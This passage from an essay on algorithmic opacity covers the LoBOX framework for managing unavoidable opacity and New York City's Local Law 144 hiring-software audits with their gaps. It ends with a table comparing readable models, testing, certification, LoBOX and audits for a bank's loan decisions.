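Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, give explanation a larger role in a framework they call LoBOX. They begin by separating opacity that an organisation could remove from opacity that comes with a complex model, and propose three stages:

1. Reduce avoidable opacity, such as vague letters, missing documents and unnecessary secrecy.
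2. Set limits around the opacity that remains, with explanations suited to each person's role and rules on how staff may use the system.
3. Base trust on institutions, through audits, ethics boards and certification.

The organisation then repeats the process as the technology and people's expectations change.

In one example, a welfare agency's algorithm rejects applicants without giving reasons. The agency responds by giving the specific reason for each refusal, citing the rule and letting applicants appeal, while the system remains complex. Rotterdam could have done much of this for the people its fraud model selected. In another example, a hospital uses an opaque network to examine chest X-rays. The hospital does not let the network act alone, records every diagnostic decision and gives patients the right to consult a human expert.

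Both examples are invented, and Herrera and Calderón have not tested their theory. Their framework also depends on who decides that a model's opacity is unavoidable. They treat the complexity of a deep network as something to manage, but Rudin's argument implies that this complexity is often avoidable too. A bank that used a neural network where a short formula worked equally well would have chosen its opacity. The first stage should therefore include trying a readable model, and Rudin's milder rule would let outsiders see the result.

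Audits have the most legal support of any part of this approach. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which doesn't require anyone to explain individual decisions. If the software selected 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 40/60, or about 0.67.

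The law does not set a minimum ratio or require auditors to check for discrimination against disabled people. An audit could therefore easily have missed what happened to Kyle Behm, whose personality test may have counted his bipolar disorder against him. Compliance is another weakness. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

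### What each alternative offers at the bank

The table compares what the applicant, the loan officer and the regulator would get from each alternative if it worked as intended.

| Alternative | Applicant | Loan officer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | A rule she can apply to her own file | A view of what the model ignores, such as savings | A rule to inspect for forbidden inputs |
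| Tested performance | Fewer wrong decisions on average, but no grounds for challenging hers | Error rates for different kinds of customer | Figures to compare between banks and over time |
| Expert certification | A check by someone qualified to make it | Stated conditions under which the model is reliable | Standards, and a certifier who answers for them |
| LoBOX | A plain reason, an appeal and access to a person | Rules on when she must decide for herself | Records of how staff used the model |
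| Independent audit | Some protection against unfair treatment of her group | Little direct help with a case | Evidence that does not come from the bank |

A bank can combine these, because a short formula is as easy to test, certify and audit as a neural network. The applicant with the mistaken late payment would do best with the readable formula and an appeal, since she could work out that correcting the record would raise her score to 2 and then ask the bank to correct it. If the bank used an opaque model, she could still ask to see her data and have it corrected, but she would have to rely on the bank to rerun the model and report the result truthfully.
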